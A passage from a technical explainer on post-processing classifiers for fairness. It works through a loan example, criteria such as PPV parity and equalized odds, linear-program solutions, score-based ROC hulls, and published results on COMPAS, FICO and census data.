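Using the midpoint means tossing a fair coin for each applicant to choose between the two rules. A group's PPV is then the average of its PPVs under the two rules, weighted by how many people each rule approves. The first and second rules approve about 386 and 600 people in A, and 90 and 130 in B. The second rule therefore has slightly more weight in A than in B, which pulls A's PPV further down.

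The mismatch is only 0.003, but it removes the guarantee that a local optimum is the best rule overall. Kim and colleagues sort fairness criteria into linear and quadratic ones on this basis, using the cells of the confusion tables as variables. Most of the criteria they list are linear. PPV parity is quadratic, because it requires

(true positives in A) × (false positives in B) = (true positives in B) × (false positives in A)

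and equal false omission rates lead to a similar product. They say that their diagnostic extends to quadratic criteria, but the optimisation problems they actually study use linear ones.

#### A trap in multiplying out

A general-purpose solver given the multiplied-out equation can return a rule that refuses everyone in B. Every term contains p1B or p0B, so setting both to zero satisfies the equation whatever the rule does in A. If the lender keeps A's predictions, this rule makes 220 errors. PPV parity is undefined for it, because B has no approved applicants and its PPV is zero divided by zero.

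Among rules that approve somebody in each group, the best makes 241.4 errors, so a solver that minimizes errors will return the meaningless answer. That best rule is the first one in the table, p0A = 2/7, which also equalized average benefit above. The same rule appears in both cases because, with a gain of 1 and a loss of 2, loans break even when two thirds of borrowers repay, and two thirds is B's PPV.

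B's PPV cannot rise above two thirds, because the yes/no predictions don't distinguish its good approvals from its bad ones. A's PPV must therefore fall, and the optimal solution lowers it by approving more of A's refused applicants. This widens the gap in selection rates from 0.275 to 0.418, in true positive rates from 0.2 to 0.257, and in false positive rates from 0.1 to 0.329. A lender who adopted PPV parity to help group B would give 86 more loans to group A and no additional loans to B.

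### Searching over linear programs

The usual repair relies on the fact that comparing a PPV with a fixed number is linear. Choose a common value v for both groups, and PPV parity becomes two linear equations:

(240 − 300v)·p1A = (300v − 60)·p0A
(60 − 90v)·p1B = (310v − 40)·p0B

The lender solves the linear program for each of many values of v and keeps the best result:

| Common PPV | p0A | p0B | Expected errors |
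|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.714 | 0.080 | 337.1 |
| 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.041 | 289.5 |
| 0.65 | 0.333 | 0.009 | 252.1 |
| 2/3 | 0.286 | 0 | 241.4 |

In each of these solutions p1 = 1 in both groups. For any v above 2/3, the program can satisfy the constraint in group B only by refusing everyone, which leaves that group's PPV undefined. At v = 0.8 it returns such a solution, with 220 errors. Jiang and Dobriban rule this out by requiring every denominator to exceed a small positive number, which adds one linear inequality per group. The best v in the example is 2/3, the upper end of the possible range, so a coarse grid can miss it. With steps of 0.1, the highest usable value is 0.6, which gives 48 more errors than 2/3. Adding the highest PPV that each group can reach to the grid avoids this.

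Celis and colleagues search over bands of PPV instead of single values. Suppose the lowest PPV must be at least τ times the highest. For a small step ε, their i-th program requires every group's PPV to lie between (i − 1)·ε and i·ε/τ. Any rule that meets the limit falls within one of these bands, and any rule within a band misses the limit by at most ε. The number of programs is τ/ε, rounded up, so an 80% limit with ε = 0.01 takes 80 programs. The base classifier would already meet that limit, since B's PPV is 83% of A's.

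Jiang and Dobriban limit the differences in PPV between groups, using the central value q that Xian and Zhao introduced for linear criteria. With a tolerance of δ, every group's PPV must lie within δ/2 of q. For a linear criterion the solver can choose q, but with PPV, q would multiply the mixing probabilities, so an outer search has to fix q first. Jiang and Dobriban prove that this search finds the true optimum. In the loan example, a tolerance of 0.05 reduces the errors from 241.4 to 219.0, with q at about 0.692.

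The search has one dimension for each linear-fractional criterion, regardless of the number of groups. Adding linear criteria to the inner program does not enlarge the search. Two linear-fractional criteria searched in steps of 0.01 require solving thousands of linear programs, although each one is tiny.

#### Results on COMPAS and census data

Jiang and Dobriban imposed four criteria at once, each with a tolerance of 0.05: statistical parity, equal true positive rates, equal false positive rates and equal PPVs. They used the COMPAS data with two groups and ACSIncome, a prediction task built from US census surveys, with five. The figures are averages over 50 runs:

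| | COMPAS, before | COMPAS, after | ACSIncome, before | ACSIncome, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Gap in selection rates | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Gap in true positive rates | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Gap in false positive rates | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Gap in PPVs | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Gap in false omission rates (no limit) | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

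The PPV gap of 0.07 exceeds the tolerance, but Jiang and Dobriban count the limit as met because the gap lies within two standard deviations. On COMPAS, the limit kept the PPV gap from growing but did not shrink it. When Xian and Zhao's method enforced only statistical parity, the gap doubled to 0.15. Accuracy came within about a percentage point of the best that any adjustment could have achieved with knowledge of the test data, so most of the loss comes from the criteria themselves. The method of Celis and colleagues also met all four limits on COMPAS, with an accuracy of 0.50.

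Jiang and Dobriban also report that their method changed few answers, about 6% on COMPAS and 3% on ACSIncome. These figures count only the random changes made after the method has chosen new cutoffs for each group. They cannot count every change from the original classifier's answers, because changing 3% of the answers can lower accuracy by at most three percentage points, and accuracy on ACSIncome fell by ten.

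Limiting the gaps in true positive rates, PPVs and false omission rates on ACSIncome required loosening the tolerance to 0.10, because at 0.05 often no rule met all the limits. Accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.57, and the gap in selection rates, which had no limit this time, doubled from 0.24 to 0.48.

### Equal PPVs and equal false omission rates together

A classifier satisfies sufficiency if, among people who receive the same answer, the outcome is equally likely in every group. For yes/no answers, this means equal PPVs and equal false omission rates. Refused applicants may care about the false omission rate, since a high rate means that a large share of them would have repaid.

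*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* first finds the best rule under PPV parity, then adds the requirement of equal false omission rates. Unless those rates already match, at least one group has to move away from its best rule. In the loan example, the false omission rate is 0.2 for group A and 0.129 for group B. A's rate cannot go any lower, so the lender has to raise B's by refusing about 47 of B's 90 approved applicants, which increases the share of repayers among the refused.

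| Criterion | Changed probabilities | TPR in A | TPR in B | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal PPVs | p0A = 0.286 | 0.857 | 0.6 | 241.4 |
| Equal false omission rates | p1B = 0.476 | 0.8 | 0.286 | 205.7 |
| Both | p0A = 0.286, p1B = 0.476 | 0.857 | 0.286 | 257.1 |

Under sufficiency, each decision, "yes" or "no", implies the same probability of repayment in both groups, but a repayer in A is three times as likely to get a loan as a repayer in B. Anyone who thinks fairness concerns the people who deserve a loan will find this hard to accept. Defenders of sufficiency can reply that, without it, a lender who treated a "yes" as equally reliable in both groups would be wrong about one of them.

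*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) solves the problem exactly, without a grid. It starts from scores that are calibrated within each group, so that, for example, 70% of the people in any group with a score of 0.7 turn out positive. Even with calibrated scores, the positive predictive value (PPV) of the decisions can still differ between groups. If a lender approves everyone above a cutoff, a group's PPV is the average score of its approved members, which depends on how that group's scores are spread out.

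Their solution is geometric. For each group, plot the reachable pairs of PPV and false omission rate. With only two possible predictions, the reachable pairs fill a rectangle:

| Group | PPV | False omission rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| B | 0.25 to 0.667 | 0.129 to 0.25 |
| Overlap | 0.5 to 0.667 | 0.2 to 0.25 |

Both groups must share a point in the overlap. The point with the fewest errors is the corner at (0.667, 0.2), the last rule in the previous table. With more than two scores, the outer boundary of each region has straight pieces and curved arcs. Benger and Ligett prove that the best point lies on the boundary of the overlap. Their algorithm follows that boundary and finds the best point on each piece by solving a quadratic equation.

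They tested the method on FICO credit scores for white and Black applicants. The most accurate unconstrained rule had an accuracy of 88.2%, with PPVs of 0.91 and 0.79 and false omission rates of 0.20 and 0.13. The fair rule had an accuracy of 86.8%, a common PPV of 0.91 and a common false omission rate of 0.23. The effect on approvals follows from the identity

selection rate = (base rate − false omission rate) / (PPV − false omission rate)

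For Black applicants, the change from 0.79 and 0.13 to 0.91 and 0.23 lowers the approval rate by roughly 15 to 18 percentage points, whatever the group's base rate. The 1.4-point loss in overall accuracy does not show this.

On census data from California, with men and women as the groups, accuracy fell only from 81.9% to 81.67%. Benger and Ligett had to estimate the calibrated scores from the data, and on new cases the groups still differed by an average of 0.0048 in PPV and 0.0037 in false omission rate. The method is less suited to many groups because, as under equalized odds, each additional group can only shrink the overlap. If the overlap is empty, every remaining solution gives everyone in at least one group the same answer.

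### The conflict with calibration and equal error rates

Criteria based on decisions, such as equal PPV, also conflict with criteria based on outcomes, such as equalized odds, when base rates differ. Under equalized odds, both groups have the same TPR, T, and the same FPR, F. The ratio of approved repayers to approved defaulters is then T to F in group A, where half the applicants would repay, and T to 3F in group B, where a quarter would. The PPVs therefore differ unless T or F is zero. In the example, the best rule under equalized odds has a PPV of 0.8 in group A and 0.571 in group B, a wider gap than the base classifier's.

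Kim and colleagues point out that calibration by itself is a linear constraint if the share of people who repay is fixed in advance for each answer. For example, the constraint might require that, in each group, two thirds of those who get a "yes" and a fifth of those who get a "no" repay. These two equations per group determine both of its mixing probabilities and give the 257-error rule above. That rule is a counterexample to their corollary that calibration and PPV parity are compatible only in special cases. Calibration in their sense gives every group the same PPV by definition.

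Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, explain the conflict for scores. They generalise the false positive rate to the average score of a group's negatives, and the false negative rate to the average shortfall from 1 among its positives. If scores are calibrated, a group's scores add up to its number of positives. Whatever score the negatives receive is therefore exactly what the positives are missing:

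(1 − base rate) × generalized FPR = base rate × generalized FNR

Calibration requires the false-negative rate (FNR) to equal the false-positive rate (FPR) in group A and to be three times the FPR in group B. On a plot of FNR against FPR, these constraints are two lines through the origin, which meet only where both rates are zero. Equalized odds requires the two groups to have the same FPR and the same FNR, so only a perfect predictor can satisfy it and be calibrated.

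Pleiss and colleagues then relax equalized odds by requiring only one quantity to be equal across groups, such as the generalized FNR or a weighted sum of the two rates. Their algorithm keeps the scores of the group with the higher rate unchanged. It raises the other group's rate by replacing the scores of a randomly chosen share of its members with that group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated, and the lender picks the share that makes the rates equal. Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other method can do better if the original scores cannot be improved.

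Sometimes even this fails. If each loan applicant's score is the share of repayers among people with the same group and original prediction, the scores are 0.8 and 0.2 in A and 0.667 and 0.129 in B. The generalized FNRs are then 0.32 in A and 0.548 in B. Replacing every score in A with the base rate of 0.5 raises A's FNR only to 0.5, so it cannot match B's. The generalized FPRs are 0.32 in A and 0.183 in B, and replacing every score in B with B's base rate raises its FPR only to 0.25, so the FPRs cannot be equalized either.

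Pleiss and colleagues ran into the same obstacle with COMPAS when they tried to equalize generalized FPRs. On income data, the method equalized men's and women's FNRs but widened the gap in FPRs. On heart-disease data, it changed little because the weighted costs were already nearly equal. They object to their own solution because it only makes one group's predictions worse and because it withholds information from randomly chosen people, which is hard to defend in a hospital or a court. They advise choosing between calibration and equal error rates instead of attempting a relaxed version of both.

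## Starting from scores, and the comparison with retraining

Most classifiers compute a score first and output "yes" when the score reaches a cutoff. A lender that keeps only the output can't tell an applicant who barely passed from one who passed easily. If a fairness criterion requires it to withdraw some loans, it has to choose the applicants at random.

Suppose the score behind the example classifier takes four values, and the classifier approves applicants who score 3 or 4:

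| Score | A, would repay | A, would default | B, would repay | B, would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 150 | 15 | 30 | 3 |
| 3 | 90 | 45 | 30 | 27 |
| 2 | 45 | 90 | 25 | 75 |
| 1 | 15 | 150 | 15 | 195 |

The counts for each answer are the same as before, and approving the 3s and 4s still makes the fewest errors, 190. The score becomes useful once a fairness criterion applies. Under the yes/no program, the lender reached equal opportunity by refusing a quarter of A's approved applicants, including about 41 of the 165 who scored 4, although ten in eleven applicants with that score would repay. With the scores, the lender can make all the refusals among the 3s, of whom only two in three would repay.

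### ROC curves and their hulls

Each threshold on the score gives a group one false positive rate and one true positive rate:

| Lowest approved score | FPR and TPR in A | FPR and TPR in B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody approved | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 4 | 0.05 and 0.5 | 0.01 and 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.1 and 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 and 0.95 | 0.35 and 0.85 |
| 1 (everyone approved) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

In the plot of TPR against FPR, these points form the group's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Equalized odds requires the groups to share a point. With one fixed threshold per group, they can do so only where their curves meet. Here the curves meet only at the two ends, where the lender approves nobody or everybody.

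A random choice between two thresholds reaches the points in between. For each applicant in A, let the lender use a threshold of 4 with probability 2/3 and a threshold of 3 with probability 1/3. Then

FPR = 2/3 × 0.05 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.1
TPR = 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 0.8 = 0.6

The lender approves all applicants in group A who score 4, one in three of those who score 3, and nobody who scores lower. This gives group A exactly the same rates as group B's original ones, which no rule based on A's yes/no answers could achieve. The lender can then leave B's decisions unchanged and satisfy equalized odds with 220 expected errors instead of 243.75.

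The region that such mixtures can reach is the curve's convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains the curve. It takes the place of the parallelogram used for yes/no predictions. Hardt and colleagues note that two thresholds are enough for any point in the hull, which holds when the curve is continuous. With only a few distinct scores, a point inside the hull may need three.

| Criterion | Expected errors, yes/no answers only | Expected errors, with the score |
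|---|---|---|
| None | 190 | 190 |
| False-positive-rate parity | 215.6 | 210 |
| Equal opportunity | 235 | 220 |
| Equalized odds | 243.75 | 220 |
| Statistical parity | 271.6 | 245 |

Equalized odds adds no more errors than equal opportunity here because B's original point happens to lie on the edge of A's hull. Using the score does not prevent levelling down, since A's TPR still falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and nobody in B gains a loan.

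For equal opportunity, Hardt and colleagues show that a continuous score removes the need for randomness, because each group has a threshold for every possible true positive rate (TPR). A score with four values is too coarse for that. Group A's thresholds give TPRs of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95, and group B's give 0.3, 0.6 and 0.85, so none of A's rates matches any of B's.

### From a search to a linear program

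The hull of a continuous curve can have a curved boundary, which no finite list of linear inequalities describes. Hardt and colleagues therefore note that their score-based problem is no longer a linear program, and they solve it by ternary search. Under equalized odds, the best common TPR at a given FPR is the lowest of the groups' hull boundaries there. The expected loss is convex along this lower boundary, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. The search compares the loss at the two FPRs that divide the range into thirds, discards the outer third next to the worse one, and repeats. About 17 rounds narrow the range by a factor of 1,000.

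A real sample contains finitely many people and therefore finitely many scores. Each hull is then a polygon, and the problem is a linear program again. For group A, the upper boundary of the hull consists of four inequalities:

TPR ≤ 10·FPR
TPR ≤ 0.4 + 2·FPR
TPR ≤ 0.7 + 0.5·FPR
TPR ≤ 0.9 + 0.1·FPR

Here we can equivalently give each combination of group and score its own chance of approval, which extends the yes/no program from four variables to eight. If q4 is the chance of approval for people in A who score 4, and so on, A's new TPR is 0.5·q4 + 0.3·q3 + 0.15·q2 + 0.05·q1. The rates, the loss and the four criteria all stay linear. This version can correct a score that ranks people badly. If A's 2s repaid more often than its 3s, the program could approve the 2s first, whereas a mixture of thresholds could at best give both the same chance of approval.

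#### Adding a tolerance

Once a criterion allows a tolerance, the groups no longer have to share a point, and a search over one number is not enough. André Cruz and Moritz Hardt give a linear program for this case in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*. Each group has two variables, its FPR and its TPR, and the limit on both gaps is r. For the loan example, write F for the false positive rates and T for the true positive rates:

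minimise 600·F + 400·(1 − T)
where F = 0.5·F_A + 0.5·F_B and T = 0.75·T_A + 0.25·T_B
subject to −r ≤ F_A − F_B ≤ r and −r ≤ T_A − T_B ≤ r
(F_A, T_A) in A's hull and (F_B, T_B) in B's hull

The weights appear because A contains half of the defaulters and three quarters of the repayers. At r = 0.05, the best rule approves half of the applicants in A with a score of 3 and makes 212.5 errors, compared with 225.9 for the yes/no program at the same tolerance.

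According to Cruz and Hardt, popular fairness software offered only exact equality, so they released their own package. Computing the scores took longer than solving the linear program, which usually took a few seconds even on datasets with more than a million rows.

### The FICO case study

Hardt and colleagues demonstrated the score-based method in 2016 on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. These were TransUnion TransRisk scores, which they treated as FICO scores, the standard US measure of creditworthiness. The groups were Asian, white, Hispanic and Black. A person counted as in default if they failed to pay on at least one account for at least 90 days over the next 18 to 24 months.

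A score of 620 was a common cutoff for loans at the best rates, and 82% of people at that score did not default. Hardt and colleagues therefore considered a lender who breaks even at 82%, for whom a false positive costs 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as a false negative. They compared the profit under each rule with the highest profit possible:

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone (race-blind) | 99.3% |
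| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | 69.8% |

Equal opportunity gave up 7.2% of the profit, less than a quarter of what statistical parity gave up. Equalized odds gave up much more than equal opportunity because the scores predicted default less accurately for the minority groups than for white people, and equalized odds limits every group to what the scores can achieve for the worst-predicted group. It also made loans slightly harder to get for people in every group who would not default.

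The race-blind rule cost almost nothing but did little for fairness, because Black people who would not default still had a much harder time qualifying than white or Asian people who would not. Statistical parity reversed this gap, making it harder for the white and Asian people to qualify.

The percentages are an illustration from old data, not an estimate of a real lender's losses. Hardt and colleagues counted a default on any account, rather than only on a new loan, because the broader measure shows the difference between equal opportunity and equalized odds more clearly. At the cutoff, 18% of people defaulted on some account, while only about 2% would have defaulted on a new loan.

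### Choosing thresholds and mixing probabilities together

Morina and colleagues handle scores differently. Each group has a single threshold τ, which turns scores into yes/no predictions, and the two mixing probabilities then apply to those predictions. The new false positive rate is

new FPR = p1·FPR(τ) + p0·(1 − FPR(τ))

For a fixed threshold, FPR(τ) is a constant and the equation is linear. If the lender also chooses the threshold, the equation is no longer linear because it multiplies two unknowns. In a finite sample, FPR(τ) also changes in jumps, and small changes in the threshold usually leave the loss unchanged. The slope of the loss is then zero, so methods that rely on it cannot determine which way to move the threshold.

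Morina and colleagues tried four variants on the Adult census data, with the 20 groups and the ratio limit on equalized odds described earlier:

| Variant | What it chooses | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Randomization only | mixing probabilities for the given yes/no predictions | 0.1423 |
| Deterministic | thresholds, with no randomness | 0.1540 |
| Sequential | the best thresholds without a fairness limit, then the mixing probabilities | 0.1415 |
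| Overall | thresholds by search, with a linear program for the probabilities at each step | 0.1417 |

Without any fairness limit, the loss was 0.1416 for the original predictions and 0.1412 for the best thresholds. Meeting the limit therefore added almost nothing to the loss when randomness was allowed. Ruling out randomness added about 0.0125 to the sequential loss, or roughly 400 more errors among 32,000 people.

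The overall variant's loss should never be higher than the sequential variant's, because it could have found the same solution. Its slightly higher loss shows that the search did not find the best solution, and Morina and colleagues say that neither variant is guaranteed to. All these losses were measured on the training data, so they don't show how the variants would perform on new people.

One threshold with two mixing probabilities is also less flexible than a mixture of thresholds. In the loan example, one threshold with two mixing probabilities cannot satisfy equalized odds with fewer than 243.75 errors, the same number as without the score. Giving each score its own probability of approval reduces this to 220 errors and requires only a linear program.

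### LinearPost: correcting the scores

Xian and Zhao's method, LinearPost, starts from a much larger linear program. Each variable is the chance that a particular person gets a particular label. The program minimizes the average estimated risk, for example the chance that the label is wrong. Each person's chances must add up to one, and the fairness criterion limits each group's rates as before.

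A solution to this program covers only the people in the sample. To decide about new applicants, Xian and Zhao correct each person's score using the dual values of the fairness constraints.

The loan example shows how. Under equal opportunity, the shadow price is 150 errors per unit of TPR gap. Take an applicant in group A whose chance of repaying is ρ. Approving this applicant instead of refusing changes the expected errors by (1 − ρ) − ρ = 1 − 2ρ. It also raises A's TPR by ρ/300, which widens the gap and adds a charge of 150 × ρ/300 = 0.5ρ. The lender should approve if

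1 − 2ρ + 0.5ρ < 0, or ρ > 2/3

In group B, an approval narrows the gap by ρ/100 and receives a credit of 1.5ρ, so the lender should approve if ρ > 1/3.5 ≈ 0.286. Without a fairness criterion, the cutoff would be 0.5 in both groups.

Applicants in group A with a score of 3 repay with probability exactly 2/3, so the corrected score ties approval and rejection for them. The lender has to approve one in three of them, but the dual variables alone don't determine that proportion. Xian and Zhao add a tiny random number to each risk estimate before solving the program, which breaks the ties with almost no loss of accuracy.

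With more than two labels, the method adds a correction to the risk of each label and picks the label with the lowest total. Xian and Zhao used it to predict 28 occupations from short biographies, where equalized odds between men and women required 3,136 constraints.

#### When the group is unknown

The same formula works if the lender doesn't observe the applicant's group, with the estimated probability of belonging to each group in place of the group label. Suppose that, under statistical parity, the cutoff is 2/3 for A and 1/4 for B. An applicant with a 60% chance of belonging to A then faces a cutoff of 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.5.

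This answers the common objection that post-processing needs the group label for every decision, but the result depends on the quality of the group estimates. Xian and Zhao prove that the final gap can exceed the tolerance by no more than a measure of the error in these estimates. It is enough for the estimates to be right on average, meaning that among people with the same risk and group estimates, the estimated share of each group matches the actual share. Poor estimates can also reduce accuracy, especially when the tolerance is small.

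A lender who later wants to approve more or fewer people has to solve the program again, since moving the cutoffs generally breaks the fairness criterion.

#### Closed language models

In 2025, Xian and colleagues applied LinearPost and two training-time methods to language models, including the closed model GPT-4o. They prompted each model to predict the outcome, such as whether a person earns more than $50,000, and to predict the person's group given each possible outcome. They then used labelled examples to adjust the resulting probabilities and passed them to the fairness method. On the Adult data, this leaves only four numbers per person. In a test of LinearPost with two open models, these four numbers gave better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness than the original table's 97 columns when there were fewer than 1,000 labelled examples. With more data, their performance levelled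 off and classifiers trained on the table did better. Leaving out the group predictions made results worse in nearly all cases. COMPAS was an exception, probably because the models predicted race poorly there.

### What good scores guarantee

Post-processing uses only the score and the group. Hardt and colleagues prove that retraining with all the features and a fairness constraint still does no better if the score equals the true chance of a positive outcome given all the features and the group.

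The proof replaces any fair classifier with one that uses only the score and group, and so could have come from post-processing. For each applicant, the new classifier picks a random person with the same group and score and returns the original classifier's decision for that person. Everyone with this group and score has the same chance of repaying, so the other features contain no further information about the outcome. The replacement therefore leaves each group's error rates and the expected loss unchanged. The argument applies to every criterion that depends only on decisions, outcomes and groups, including nonlinear ones such as PPV parity.

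Real scores are imperfect, and Hardt and colleagues also bound the resulting loss for equalized odds and equal opportunity. For each group, each outcome and each cutoff, compare the share of people above the cutoff under the real score and under the perfect one. If d is the largest difference, then

expected loss ≤ lowest possible loss under the criterion + 2√2·d

when each error costs at most 1. For d = 0.01, this allows up to 28 extra errors per 1,000 people. In the loan example, equalized odds adds 30 errors in total, so the guarantee means little unless the score is very close to perfect. Nor can a lender calculate d, because nobody knows the perfect score.

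### When retraining does better

If a classifier returns only "yes" or "no", retraining it under equalized odds does, in theory, at least as well as post-processing it. Tang and Zhang prove that post-processing such a classifier is equivalent to training under equalized odds with an extra restriction. The restriction is that, among people in the same group with the same original prediction, those who would repay and those who would default must have the same average chance of a final "yes". Removing this restriction can't make the best solution worse.

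The 220-error rule for the loan example violates this restriction. Among A's originally approved applicants, it keeps 180 of the 240 who would repay (75%) but only 30 of the 60 who would default (50%), a difference that no value of p1 can produce. Tang and Zhang explain that their theorem covers only the post-processing of yes/no answers, so it does not contradict the result for perfect scores.

The theorem compares the best possible solutions. In practice, a developer may train a type of model that cannot express the post-processed rule, such as one that ignores the group label. The training algorithm may also fail to find the best model.

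#### A counterexample for scores

Post-processing can do worse than training with a fairness constraint, even when it starts from a score. Blake Woodworth and colleagues constructed such cases in 2017. Xian and Zhao explain that this can happen if the developer trains within a restricted class of models that does not contain the perfect score.

An invented case shows the mechanism. A lender has 1,000 applicants, 800 from a majority group and 200 from a minority, and half of each group would repay. Its model may use only one of two facts:

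| Fact | Correct in the majority | Correct in the minority | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit file | 95% | 50% | 40 + 100 = 140 |
| Bank record | 80% | 80% | 160 + 40 = 200 |

Each percentage applies equally to repayers and defaulters. Training without a fairness constraint selects the credit file because it makes fewer errors. But in the minority, the credit file is no better than a coin toss, with a TPR and an FPR of 0.5. Post-processing this classifier to satisfy equalized odds therefore forces the TPR to equal the FPR in both groups, and every such rule makes 500 errors.

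Training under equalized odds selects the bank record instead. Its TPR is 0.8 and its FPR is 0.2 in both groups, so it satisfies the criterion with 200 errors. Post-processing fails here because the lender discarded the bank record before considering fairness, and no adjustment of the credit-file score can recover the information in that record.

If the model could use both facts and the group label, the difference would disappear. The score would rely on the bank record for the minority, and post-processing would reach the same 200 errors, the fewest any fair rule can make. Xian and Zhao also cite a 2023 result by Globus-Harris and colleagues that a score can match constrained training without being perfect. The score must satisfy a form of multicalibration, which means being right on average within many overlapping subsets of people. The credit-file score fails even a simple check of this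 kind, because 86% of applicants with a good file repay overall, but only 50% do in the minority.

### A test of 11,000 models

*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* reports the largest test described here of whether such cases matter in practice. Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to post-processing in two ways. Post-processing had to satisfy the fairness criterion exactly, while rival methods left some gap between groups and kept more accuracy as a result. The comparisons also used different underlying models for different methods, so a better model could be mistaken for a better fairness method.

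Cruz and Hardt introduced "unprocessing" to remove the second problem. They take a model trained to be fair and choose new thresholds for each group that maximise accuracy with no fairness constraint. This shows how good the model's scores are, and post-processing can then start from the same scores.

The main data were five prediction tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey, a large US household survey, such as predicting income, employment and commuting time. Each dataset had between 0.6 and 2.3 million rows, and the groups were the four largest racial categories. On each task, Cruz and Hardt trained 50 versions of each of 20 algorithms. Four were standard methods without a fairness constraint, and the other 16 each combined one of these methods with one of five fairness techniques that act before or during training. They then repeated the five tasks with only two racial groups and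 added a medical survey of about 49,000 people, for a total of 11,000 models.

On each dataset they selected the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, ignoring fairness. They post-processed it for equalized odds at tolerances 0.01 apart and compared the results with all 1,000 original models on new data. In all 11 settings, the post-processed model matched or beat every other model at every level of fairness, within statistical error.

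Fairness techniques in training can still be useful. On three of the five main tasks, a model trained with one produced the most accurate scores. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computing may be part of the reason, since training with some of these techniques takes ten to a hundred times as long as training the base model. But once a model had produced the scores, adjusting each group's thresholds was enough to reach the best trade-offs.

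Cruz and Hardt tested their findings on tables of data, not on images or text. On tables, gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, probably comes close to the perfect score. The results also cover only equalized odds and five of the many competing techniques. Some settings were easy, because with two racial groups the most accurate models on two of the tasks already had gaps below 0.01. The margins of error were wide on the medical survey, the smallest dataset.

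Smaller comparisons are less favourable to post-processing. In Tang and Zhang's experiments with logistic regression, post-processing yes/no predictions had the smallest violation of equalized odds but not the lowest error. In Xian and Zhao's tests on scores, with the group label hidden at decision time, methods that act during training were sometimes more accurate than LinearPost, but in most cases they could not make the gaps as small, especially with several labels. Xian and Zhao attribute this to the difficulty of the training problem, which a linear program avoids. One of the training methods has to train many classifiers and combine them, and another trains two networks with opposing objectives.

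For a lender with tabular data and group labels, the evidence favours training the most accurate score possible and then post-processing it. The invented case suggests first checking how well the score predicts in each group. If it predicts poorly in one group, the lender should look for features that work better there and retrain. Hardt and colleagues similarly advise using post-processing only when investing in better features and more data is no longer an option.

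## Estimating the coefficients from data

So far the 1,000 loan applicants have stood for the whole population, so every rate was known exactly. In practice, a lender estimates the rates from a sample of past cases and applies the resulting rule to new applicants. The fairness constraints then hold exactly in the sample but only approximately for the new applicants.

### The size of the error

Group B's TPR of 0.6 comes from 100 people who would repay. If they are a random sample, the standard error, meaning the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, is

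√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049

With 1,000 repayers from group B, the standard error of that group's TPR would be about 0.015. Group A's TPR comes from 300 repayers and has a standard error of 0.023. The estimated gap between the two TPRs is 0.2, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.09 to 0.31, so the classifier almost certainly favours A's repayers, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

Under equal opportunity, the lender sets p1A to the ratio of the two estimates, 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. If B's true TPR is 0.65, this rule lowers A's TPR to 0.6 and leaves a gap of 0.05 in the other direction. Over many samples the remaining gap centres on zero, with a spread that depends on the sample size:

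| Applicants in the sample | Repayers in B | Standard error of B's TPR | Standard deviation of the remaining gap | Chance that it is below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.049 | 0.052 | 66% |
| 4,000 | 400 | 0.024 | 0.026 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.016 | over 99% |

With 1,000 applicants, correcting a gap of 0.2 is still worthwhile. But correcting a gap of 0.04 would on average leave it about the same size, and the lender would make more errors.

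The solver uses all of the tolerance, so none of it is left as a safety margin. With a tolerance of 0.05, the best rule has a gap of exactly 0.05 in the sample, so the true gap is larger than 0.05 about half the time. To keep the true gap below 0.05 in 95% of samples of 10,000 people, the lender would have to set the tolerance to about 0.02.

### Keeping the fitting data separate from the training data

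A larger sample does not help if it is the classifier's own training data. Classifiers usually make fewer mistakes on their training cases than on new ones, and a very flexible model can memorise the training cases, which gives it a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0 on them in both groups. With no gap to close, the linear program leaves every prediction unchanged, so new applicants face the full gap of 0.2.

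Milder overfitting is also harmful, especially if it is worse in the smaller group. Suppose the true positive rates on the training data are 0.82 in A and 0.75 in B, but the actual rates are 0.8 and 0.6. The program sets p1A to about 0.915, which lowers A's actual TPR to 0.73 and leaves a gap of 0.13 between the groups.

Awasthi and colleagues avoid the problem by splitting one of their datasets into three equal parts, for training the classifier, fitting the mixing probabilities and testing the result. Putzel and Lee use random forests, which combine many decision trees trained on different random parts of the data. To predict for each person, they use only the trees whose training data did not include that person. They can therefore estimate error rates on unseen people without setting data aside.

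### Small groups

Sampling error is largest when several attributes together define the groups, because some groups then contain few people. Morina and colleagues compare three ways of estimating the ratio between the highest and lowest group rates.

Smoothing adds α imaginary positives and β imaginary negatives to every group:

estimated rate = (positives + α) / (people + α + β)

Smoothing avoids rates of zero, which would make a ratio infinite. In a small group, however, the ratio depends mostly on α and β. For example, if a group of 15 people has no positives and the comparison group has a rate of 0.5, the ratio is about 750 with α = β = 0.01 and 8.5 with α = β = 1. Smoothing therefore relies on the user to choose sensible values, and it gives no measure of uncertainty.

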